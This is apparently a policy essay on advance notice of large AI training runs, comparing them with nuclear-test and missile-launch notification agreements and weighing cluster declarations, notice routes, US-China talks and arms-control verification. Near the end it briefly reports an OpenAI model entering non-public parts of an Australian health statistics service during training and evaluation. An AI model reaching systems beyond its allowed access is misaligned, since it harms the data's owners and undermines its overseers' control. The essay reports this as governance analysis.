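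Companies building the most advanced models choose bigger and longer runs. An Epoch AI researcher, commenting under the forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, put recent large runs at up to 90 days, with Meta's Llama 3 as the example. In a November comment on the same forum, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gave outside estimates of three to four months for the biggest runs. Epoch AI finds that frontier training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, 90 days in 2024 would have become about six months by 2026, so the growth may have slowed, though a forum comment is thin evidence.

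There is also an economic reason not to train for very long. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts earlier, the run gets more time but uses older chips and algorithms. With a run of *d* years and technology improving at a continuous yearly rate *g*, the useful computation is proportional to *d* × e^(−*gd*), which is greatest when *d* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computation for the money:

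*g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so *d* ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

The estimate is sensitive to the speed of progress. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the longest worthwhile run would last 5.7 months, or about 174 days. A 200-day notice period would then be longer than any run worth doing. Faster AI progress therefore leaves less time to give notice when other governments would most want it.

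But a long run adds to the warning. A nuclear explosion is over in an instant, so all the warning has to come beforehand. If a developer gives 30 days' notice of a 100-day training run, the recipient learns of it 130 days before it ends. Not all of that time is safe, because the developer can save and use a partly trained model before the run ends. Even so, short notice of a training run is more useful than the same notice of a nuclear test.

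### How firm the plans are

Developers settle the details late because they are still experimenting. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who says a company wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to a large run. If an experiment produces a better design in March, a run planned for April may need a different number of operations or a later start.

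These experiments use most of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the estimates are 12.3 and 22.6 per cent, based on periods in 2024 and 2025. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably made up a larger share of computing operations than of spending. Even so, notices of final runs alone would have left out most of these companies' research computation.

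Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how one model was developed in stages. The team first tested each design change on a "ladder" of smaller trial models, added the successful changes to the next version and repeated the process. It then trained the full model on 30 trillion tokens, and on another 3.55 trillion in a stage it calls mid-training. The model has 34.7 billion active parameters, so by the usual formula these two stages took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Next the team used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding, and one for helpfulness and safety, and combined their abilities in a single model.

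The full-scale training had a clear start, which a notice could have announced. Its end is harder to identify because the work split into three branches that later rejoined. Adding a fourth branch, or training one of the three for longer, would have changed the total amount of training without anyone starting a new run.

Long-range plans are even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes how OpenAI used a smaller final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. A forecast of steady growth would have put GPT-5 in the wrong size band. Dates can change too. R&D World reports that xAI missed a planned launch of its Grok 5 model at the end of 2025, and CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, gives a later target, before the end of 2026. Testing or marketing can delay a launch, so this doesn't prove that training started late.

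Developers rarely publish how many runs they restart or abandon, so the share of planned runs that go ahead roughly on time is unknown outside the companies. This share is the most important figure for designing a notice, and a government could ask developers for it privately before settling on a lead time.

### A sample notice

A workable notice schedule could keep the stages of the 1990 schedule but shorten most of the intervals. The version below assumes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, counting all the computation used to train one set of parameters. The last column shows an imaginary run on the cluster from the 29-day example.

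| Message | When due | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly forecast | 1 December | Number of runs expected in each FLOP band; clusters in use or due to open | Two runs of 1 to 3 × 10^26; no new clusters |
| First notice | 30 days before the start window opens | FLOP band, start window, site or sites, expected length | 1 to 3 × 10^26; 5 to 25 April; cluster A or B; 40 to 50 days |
| Confirmation | 48 hours before the start | Start date; site; FLOP already used on the same parameters | 12 April; cluster A; none |
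| Notice of change | Within 7 days of the decision | Whatever has changed | Moving to cluster B on 3 May |
| Closing report | 30 days after training stops | Total FLOP, dates, sites, whether training may resume | 1.5 × 10^26; 12 April to 27 May; A and B; yes |

The forecast comes in December because one made in June, as in the nuclear schedule, would be too old by the end of the year it covered. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At fourfold growth, spending multiplies by nine over the 19 months from June to the end of the following year, and by about four and a half over the 13 months from December. Even the smaller increase is large, so the forecast should give only a number of runs in broad bands.

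Announcing a run 30 days ahead is a compromise. By then the developer should have reserved the chips and finished most of its experiments, although some companies may decide later. The start window lets a run slip by up to three weeks without a new message. A single date would be wrong so often that recipients would stop paying attention to corrections.

The paperwork should be manageable for each company. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published results for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. That is about three a year, though OpenAI may have trained others, and later rounds of reinforcement learning would require more notices.

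### Four difficult cases

A training run can grow past the notification threshold after it starts. Suppose a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 23 days on the same cluster, and sends no notice because the run is below the threshold of 10^26. On day 20 the model is still improving quickly, so the developer adds ten days. The run will now cross the threshold on day 29 and finish on day 33 with 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer reports its decision on day 27, the last day permitted, the recipient hears two days before the crossing and six days before the end.

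The start window is useless in this case, but the site, the revised FLOP band and the closing report are still useful. Adding chips during a run would shorten the warning further, and Epoch AI believes that developers can do this with newly acquired chips. Setting the notice threshold below the size that concerns governments would help, as it does with measurement errors, but the margin would have to be wider, with the threshold perhaps as low as 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Nuclear tests have less of this problem because nobody can prolong an explosion on the day of the test.

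The developer in the table moves its run to another cluster after three weeks, perhaps because cluster A has a fault or a customer needs that cluster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second can transfer in under three minutes. The full record needed to resume training is several times larger but still easy to send. After the move, the FLOP band and start date in the notice are still correct, but the site is correct only if the notice listed both clusters.

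Some runs use several sites from the start. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples. A list of possible sites is therefore more realistic than a single location, but it must be short. A company with 20 data centres that named all of them would disclose almost nothing about the run. The Soviet notice for Zapad-81 was similarly vague about location, giving an area about the size of Poland.

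If the developer cancels before the start, the whole first notice turns out to be wrong. This does little harm, as with the tests that Moscow announced in 1991 and never carried out, provided the developer reports the cancellation promptly. But the chips will not stay idle, so the recipient will want to know whether the developer has scheduled another large run in the same slot. That run needs its own notice, possibly less than 30 days ahead.

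A run that stops partway needs a closing report, because the developer may keep the parameters. Suppose it stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and resumes two months later under a new project name with another 5 × 10^25. The report lets the recipient add the two amounts and get 1.4 × 10^26, rather than mistake the second stage for a small new run that needs no notice. A company could also get around the rule by cancelling often. If it announced a run every month but carried out only two a year, its notices would be accurate about the runs that took place but useless for predicting them. The yearly forecast, which would have listed only two runs, would help to expose this.

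A developer may keep improving a model through reinforcement learning for a year or more without repeating the initial pretraining, so there may be no clear start to announce. The gains can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A notice that covered only pretraining would have missed this improvement.

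A start window and an end date mean little for a model that is trained continuously. The developer could instead report the model's cumulative FLOP every three months, with a forecast for the next three. If a model has taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP and its developer spends another 10^25 a week on it, the forecast would be an additional 1.3 × 10^26 by the end of the quarter. The US Commerce Department proposed similar quarterly filings in 2024, with a six-month horizon. It also defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including reinforcement learning, so continuous training would not have been exempt just because it had no clear start date.

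| Field | Grows past the threshold | Moves | Cancelled | No clear start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP band | Works once revised | Works | Replaced by FLOP used so far | Works as a running total |
| Start window | Too late | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Site | Works | Works as a short list | Shows where chips are now free | Works as a short list |
| Expected length | Needs revision | Needs revision | Fails | Fails |
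| Closing report | Works | Works | Works if training had begun | Becomes a quarterly report |

The FLOP figure is the most reliable part of an announcement, and the dates are the least reliable. This is a problem because the purpose of advance notice is to let others know when a run will happen.

### Announcing clusters instead

A cluster avoids most of these problems. It has a fixed location, its builders know roughly when it will open, and abandoning it halfway wastes a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates the typical cost at 44 billion dollars per gigawatt of server power. Outsiders already make useful forecasts from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecasts that no site will be meaningfully larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and names two that should follow around the start of 2028.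 A government could announce such dates a year ahead with reasonable confidence and correct them as construction progressed.

A cluster is also easier to define than a run. The Commerce Department's proposed rule specified network connections faster than 300 gigabits a second as well as the peak of 10^20 operations a second, and an engineer can check both figures without asking what the company intends to train. Because builders open the largest sites in phases, each expansion would need its own entry. CometAPI's account of a SpaceX filing describes a single planned phase at Colossus 2 with at least 220,000 new chips, more than many whole clusters contain.

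A declaration of clusters also covers the experiments and abandoned models that notices of final runs leave out. In April 2026 Elon Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, according to Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once*. Depending on their size, those models might have needed up to seven notices, but one cluster declaration would cover them all. The difference between the number of notices and declarations is likely to grow, since Epoch AI projects that by 2030 tens to hundreds of models will exceed the training thresholds it examined.

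A cluster declaration cannot predict a training run. The 10^20 cluster could complete twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, or none if it only served users, and the declaration would be the same. The declaration might not identify the developer either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A company can therefore begin a major project in a building that someone else declared two years earlier. The American proposal applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, and it is unclear whether renting one for three months would count. A company could also avoid declaring by keeping each of its clusters just under 10^20 and training across several of them, unless the rule applied to the total capacity the company controlled.

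Announcing clusters is therefore better for long-range warning than announcing runs. A rival can learn from it how much training could happen next year, which is about as much as most developers could honestly say that far ahead. Only a notice of the run itself can show whether a large run is about to start, and 30 days is a more realistic lead time for that notice than 200. Governments could ask for both kinds of notice, and use a cluster's declared peak instead of an outside estimate when they check whether an announced run would fit on it.

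## Who sends the notice and who receives it

An accurate, timely notice can still fail if it goes to the wrong office. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up an office in each capital to send and receive notices. These Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened on 1 April 1988 and still operate. An AI scheme could copy much of how they work, but it would depend on private companies for information because they train most of the large models.

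### The Risk Reduction Centers

The American centre belongs to the State Department and the Russian one to the Ministry of Defence. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes the routine in Washington, where technical staff are on duty 24 hours a day. They translate each incoming message at once, forward it to the agencies concerned and send out American messages. Every two hours, staff at the two centres contact each other to test the line.

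Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had hoped for centres where officials would also discuss nuclear doctrine and handle crises. The centres both governments accepted mainly transmit messages required by other agreements. This limited role may have helped them last, since it left little to argue about, and governments kept finding new uses for the line. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year, under two agreements. By 1997, according to the Federation of American Scientists, it handled 15,000 messages under 20 agreements with many countries. These messages included notices of European military exercises.

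Staff can also use the line for messages that no agreement requires. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on higher alert, which Moscow might have found threatening. The military link in the Pentagon was down, so the State Department sent a message through the centre to explain that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

### Notice of missile launches and strategic exercises

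A missile test can look like an attack for its first few minutes, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in May 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. It stays valid for four days, so the sender does not need to send another if bad weather delays a test from 10 May to 12 May. A day's warning is enough because the recipient only has to recognise the launch on radar, whereas inspectors at a nuclear test needed months to prepare.

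The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1989, requires each country to notify the other in advance of one exercise with heavy bombers each year. Later agreements extended launch notices to other countries.

| Agreement | Lead time | What it covers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1988 | 24 hours | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | No reported disruption |
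| US–Soviet, 1989 | 14 days | One exercise a year with heavy bombers | In regular use |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | No fixed period | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | Patchy |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | 72 hours before a five-day window | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | Each side complains of missing notices |
| China–Russia, 2009 | 24 hours to 30 days | Missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired towards the other country; space rockets | Confidential; extended to December 2030 |

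*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of these agreements, reports no known disruption to the 1988 agreement since it took effect. The notices are confidential, so this mostly means that neither government has complained in public. But Russia did notify Washington before it fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024. The notice reduced the danger that Americans would mistake the launch for an attack on the United States, though it did not make the attack on Ukraine less hostile.

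The Hague Code, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 countries have joined, has done worse. The United States held back its notices while it waited for separate arrangements with Russia. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, partly because, it said, the United States was not complying. The United States began sending notices in 2010 to encourage Russia to reciprocate. China, Pakistan and North Korea have never joined.

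India and Pakistan send each other notice of missile tests through their foreign ministries and embassies. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. The two countries' notification agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and no country can give advance notice of an accident. India could have explained the launch at once over one of its hotlines to Pakistan, but it acknowledged it only two days later, at a press conference. Rivals therefore need a way to report accidents as well as planned activities.

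Russia sought the 2009 agreement with China because most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles fly north or north-east, towards Russian territory. Since the agreement's first five years ended, each side has been allowed to leave out two launches a year, so it can keep some launches secret without violating the agreement. The same exemption would be far too generous for AI if a country had only three or four large training runs a year.

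More ambitious plans have failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their countries' early-warning systems. It never opened, because the two governments disagreed about missile defence and could not settle funding, liability and tax.

The American and Russian agreements on launches and exercises are still in force in 2026, although New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February. As of May, Alberque and colleagues had seen neither side accuse the other of stopping its launch notices. The two countries probably exchange far fewer messages than before, since New START alone had produced more than 25,000.

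### China's notice in September 2024

China has no launch notification agreement with the United States, but it notified Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific on 25 September 2024. It was China's first such test over that ocean since 1980. Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand reportedly received notices too, but French Polynesia, a French territory, complained that nobody had told it.

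Alberque and colleagues think China wanted to avoid condemnation from its neighbours for such an unusual test. They hope the two governments can turn this one notice into a formal agreement, but the earlier record gives limited grounds for optimism. In 2014 the two militaries signed a memorandum on announcing major activities, but it does not oblige either side to announce any. Calls on their telephone line require 48 hours' notice, except in an emergency. In August 2022 China cut off defence contacts, and most high-level contacts resumed only after a summit in November 2023.

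China regularly warns pilots and ships to avoid areas where it will test missiles. These warnings are addressed to everyone and give the place and time of the danger, but they need not mention a missile. China seems to find issuing public warnings easier than making a promise to the United States. A public register of training runs might appeal to China for the same reason, but it would have less practical need to announce training runs because they pose no danger to passing aircraft.

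### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket after notifying the Russian Foreign Ministry, following established procedures. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the Defence Ministry or the crews of Russia's early-warning radars, and Russian officers mistook the rocket for an American submarine-launched missile. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount that he and his senior commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases" from which they could authorise a strike.

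The notice was accurate and early enough, but it was in another ministry and had not reached the radar crews. A better radar would not have helped, because the crews had already detected the rocket.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the message would have reached the right people if Norway had sent it through Russia's Risk Reduction Center. This is plausible, since the centre is part of the Defence Ministry, but a duty officer there could also forget to pass on a message. The 1988 agreement did not apply, because Norway was not a party and a research rocket is not a strategic missile. As a safeguard, the recipient could confirm that the radar crews have the notice. Confirmation only that the Foreign Ministry had received the message would have falsely reassured the Norwegians.

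For AI, the people who most need the notice may be the intelligence analysts who watch foreign data centres. If they see a huge cluster start up and haven't been told about it, they may report a secret project to their leaders when a trade ministry already has the explanation. They would at least have days to ask around, whereas Yeltsin had minutes.

### Private companies and rented clusters

A government that tests a missile knows the launch date because its own forces chose it. For most large training runs, a company chooses the date, and its government may know nothing about it.

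Space launches offer a partial precedent. The Hague Code covers space rockets, and private companies now launch many of them. An American company needs a federal licence to launch, so the government learns about the flight and can tell others. The US government requires no comparable licence for AI training and no longer makes companies report planned runs.

Rented clusters make it harder to decide which government should send the notice. Suppose a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia for a training run, from an operator based in Singapore. The company knows the planned FLOP and dates, while the operator knows which building the chips are in and can measure their power use. China can pressure the company, Malaysia can inspect the building, and Singapore can demand the operator's records. An agreement between the United States and China that covered only training on their own territory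 would not cover this run.

The China–Russia launch agreement avoids that gap because it covers launches that either country carries out from abroad, as well as foreign space launches from its own territory. An AI agreement could cover every run by a country's companies and every run on its soil. A run by one member country's company in another member country would then need two notices, perhaps with a shared reference number so that nobody counted it twice.

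Chinese companies would have good reason to keep quiet about such rentals. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened controls on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A notice that named the data centre could help American officials cut off the company's access.

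### Three routes for a notice

| Route | Who could enforce it | Who would learn of the run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to its own government | That government, by law | Domestic officials | A rival learns nothing |
| Government to government | Neither side, except by stopping its own notices | The rival government | The sender depends on what companies report |
| Company to the public or an international body | National governments, if they pass laws | Everyone, or the body's members | Companies may say little, or use the notice as advertising |

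Reporting by companies to their own government, as in the European Union, is the easiest of these arrangements to enforce, but it does not reduce a rival government's surprise unless the company's government passes the information on.

A notice from one government to another would reach the audience that the nuclear and missile agreements were meant to inform. The sending government would also be vouching for the information to some extent, since it would look foolish or dishonest if the announced run turned out to be something else. But it would first have to get the facts from the company.

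A public notice would reach everyone at once, including governments too small to have their own agreement with Washington or Beijing. It would also reach competitors and investors, so a company might time its notice to help raise money, or describe a run so vaguely that the notice revealed nothing.

An international body could keep the details confidential, but no suitable body exists yet. The United Nations has a scientific panel that reports on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in the summer of 2026 with all 193 member states invited, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Neither can do the work of a duty office. Broad membership is also of limited use when some of the most important countries stay out, as with the Hague Code.

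The most practical arrangement would probably combine the first two routes. A company would report to its own government, which would check the form and forward an agreed part of it to the rival. The 30-day lead time in the sample schedule leaves room for this. If each government needed three days to process the notice, the recipient would still have more than three weeks before the run could start. But the extra steps create more places for a message to get lost, as one did in Moscow in 1995.

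### Official talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, during the Biden administration, and then none for more than two years, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume the dialogue.

The first new round took place that September in the United States, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side in the earlier dialogue, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains. This time the Treasury led. The Treasury may be well placed to keep the talks going, because both governments care about trade. But it does not watch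 foreign data centres, so it would have to pass any notice to the agencies that do.

Later that month the two presidents agreed on the channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". The two terms evidently mean the same thing, but a notice form would need shared definitions, especially of FLOP and of what counts as one run.

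Much about the channel is still unsettled. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The governments had planned another round of the dialogue for November but had not announced a separate date.

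Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides in the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. None of these public statements mentions advance notice of training runs.

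The incident channel could still provide the staff and equipment for such notices, and it might even work better if it carried them. An alert line with no routine traffic could go unused for months, and nobody would know whether anyone still answered at the other end. Suppose ten companies in the two countries each carried out three notifiable runs a year, about OpenAI's recent rate. With a first notice, a confirmation and a closing report for each run, the line would carry 90 messages a year, or nearly two a week. This is a twentieth of what the American centre exchanged with Moscow in its first year, so staff would get some practice but would still need to test the line regularly.

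### What a government could promise

A government can make firmer promises about its own conduct than about its companies' conduct. For example, Washington could promise to forward every notice from an American company within three days of receiving it, and any failure to do so would be its own fault. But it could not honestly promise that no American company would train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without notice, because a company might hide a run or miscalculate its size.

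The first kind of promise would not be worth much unless the US government had a law requiring companies to report their training runs, or agreements with the few that train the largest models. Without either, it would have very little to forward. The Chinese government can probably get information from Chinese companies more easily, but American officials would have no way of knowing whether it had asked them.

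When companies do the training, governments can also blame them for missing notices. If an American submarine fired a test missile without notice, Moscow would know that the US government was responsible. If a Chinese company started an unannounced training run, Beijing could say that the company had failed to report it, and Washington would struggle to tell whether that was true. An agreement could require the government to investigate a missing notice and report back within, say, ten days. If a government repeatedly blamed its companies, the other side would then start to suspect that it was withholding notices deliberately.

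Both sides would also need to see the exchange as fair. The White House (1988) pointed out that both superpowers launched long-range missiles from time to time for tests and training, so each had something to announce. With AI, the United States would probably have to disclose more because it has more of the largest clusters. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip supply. A single FLOP threshold might therefore produce twenty American notices a year and five Chinese ones. Congress might object, even though the difference would only reflect how much each country trains.

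One way round this might be to follow the 1989 exercise agreement, which requires one notice a year from each side regardless of how many exercises it holds. The United States and China could each announce their three largest planned runs. Both would then send the same number of notices, but the United States could leave out many runs bigger than any China had announced. A fixed number might be acceptable at first, while officials get used to the exchange. To prevent much surprise, an agreement on training runs would eventually have to cover every run above the threshold.

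Both sides should also begin on the same day. Under the Hague Code, one party waited years to start sending notices, which gave the other a reason to stop sending its own. A trial month with invented notices would let the two offices find misrouted messages before they exchange real information.

### What the recipient could do with it

A radar crew with a launch notice can compare the time and place with what it sees and decide that no attack is under way. An official who reads that an American company will start a run of 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP in April has no such decision to make, but she can check whether the cluster is big enough and estimate when a new model might appear. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials expect even ordinary talks to give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Regular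 notices would probably add to that insight.

To use a notice well, its recipient would need colleagues who understand AI training and have the authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, support from the two leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process". The recipient should also be able to ask questions. An American company might refuse to answer Beijing directly, but the US government could ask the company and decide how much of the answer to pass on.

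The clearest immediate use of a notice might come when something goes wrong during training. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If officials who discover such an intrusion already have a notice of the run, they have a company to contact and a possible explanation other than a deliberate attack. They would still have to check, since an attacker could use a model under development as cover. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped in this case, because Australia needed the information.

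## What a notice gives away, and whether warning calms a race

A government that receives 30 days' notice of a rival's training run learns roughly how large the run will be, when it will start and which clusters could host it. The rival may have good reasons to keep all of this secret, which leads to a serious objection to advance notice:

1. A notice detailed enough to reassure a rival also reveals how fast the sender is moving, how much computing power it has and where that power is.
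2. The rival can use this information to speed up its own work, steal the model or sabotage the run.
3. The country in the lead has the most to lose, so it will refuse to give notice or will give false notice.

Research on arms control supports the claim that information which reassures rivals also tends to reveal secrets. It is less certain that the leader in the race would refuse to give notice, because that depends on how much it expects its lead to be worth.

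### Why arms control is rare

States could save a lot of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. But the inspectors would also see things unrelated to the agreement.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other wants to catch it. The first state can stay closed, which leaves the other to rely on spies and satellites, or it can open itself to monitoring. If we ignore the discount on later payoffs, the first state keeps its promise when

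S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λ × G − k

Suppose the two states save 10 by keeping the agreement (S), which is also the most that one can offer the other for complying. A secret attempt to arm has a 10 per cent chance of success (λ), a cost of 1 (k) and a gain of 60 if it succeeds (G). Monitors then have to catch at least 44 per cent of attempts that have not yet succeeded (τ). If the chance of success were only 5 per cent, catching 16 per cent would be enough.

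Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum. Monitoring must not reveal so much that the state doing it would gain more by attacking or outbuilding its rival than by keeping the agreement. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement can work.

The historical cases fit this fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction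 as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that refused to announce training runs because it feared sabotage might arouse the same suspicion.

Advance notice does not limit anything, so a state has less reason to cheat on it than on a cap. But notice also saves both sides less than a cap would, so even a modest leak of information could outweigh the benefit. Coe and Vaynman assume that states already publish whatever they benefit from publishing. AI companies roughly fit this assumption, since they advertise new data centres but rarely announce the start of a run. A notice would therefore mostly contain facts that the sender had preferred to keep quiet.

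### Where training clusters fall

Some technologies are easier to monitor safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. Wide use makes inspections riskier, because an inspector who examines one application may learn about many others.

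| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. A technology's place in the table can also change. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so the United States demanded inspections, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos and the space rockets looked different, and American negotiators dropped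 the demand for inspections.

Training clusters seem to belong in the dead zone. The same chips can train a model for a bank or an army, and the operator can switch from one to the other without altering the building. Companies, scientists and governments share the capacity. Clusters are expensive and few are very large, so they are less widespread than drones, but their models go into a huge range of products. Vaynman and Volpe expect these problems to prevent international controls on military AI. They suggest that governments manage how states use such technologies instead of limiting what states possess.

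A notice rule that covers every large run avoids part of the difficulty, because nobody has to decide whether a run is military. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions avoided judging intent in much the same way. Inspectors would only have to distinguish training from inference, which they may be able to do with a power meter. That would make clusters more like warships and aircraft, though inspectors could still learn too much.

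Vaynman and Volpe's forecast about AI also goes beyond their evidence. They left out means of production and technologies that only improve other weapons, and a training cluster resembles a factory more than a weapon. The forecast may still be right if, as they think, most of the technologies they left out are both hard to distinguish and widely used.

### Daley's case and its feedback loop

Daley applies this research to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and allow the run to be monitored. Laboratories, cloud companies and cluster operators would keep records that are hard to alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if they did not match. This agreement would require much more than advance notice, so it would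 also expose more information.

He draws three warnings from the history of arms control:

- Evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets. A monitor who checks the size of a run may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do national-security work.
- Better analysis helps spies as well as monitors. Even summary reports, collected over months, can show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival can store them until it has better AI to analyse them with.
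- Politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable, as they did in the 1963 dispute over inspections, so opponents of an agreement can always demand more proof.

Daley mainly argues that these problems make each other worse. A country that fears spying shares less data, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Opponents in the rival country use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore make agreement harder.

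The loop is plausible, but Daley argues for it without measuring it, and Coe and Vaynman describe a case where the opposite happened. Between the failed freeze talks of 1964 and the first strategic arms agreement of 1972, better spy satellites made it possible to limit missiles. The Soviet Union did not supply the satellite pictures, so it could not restrict them. The loop should matter more for meters and records that the monitored country has to supply, and checking the start of a training run would depend heavily on those.

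Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate its finding on compliance from everything else it collects, and the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors recorded, kept and passed on. Negotiators did something similar for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to its own plants. American officials later devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted ones.

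Nobody has yet shown that AI monitoring can do this against a determined state. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he does not think it settles the question for a whole agreement. He also wants experts to test suspected ways of cheating under conditions agreed beforehand, and to have the results independently replicated, so that opponents cannot produce a new technical objection each time a deal is close.

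### Location, theft and sabotage

The location of a large cluster is often already public, so a foreign intelligence agency would learn little from a list of sites. It would learn much more from a notice that linked one of those sites to a particular run and date.

Suppose a company has 20 known data centres. Without a notice, a thief has to work out which of them will hold the next important model. If a notice names one site, a start date of 12 April and a length of 45 days, the thief knows to look there in late May, when the parameters will be most valuable. A saboteur could use the same dates. If the saboteur cut the power on day 40, the developer would lose only the repair time and the work since the last saved copy. Secretly corrupting the training data could do more harm, because the developer might not notice for weeks.

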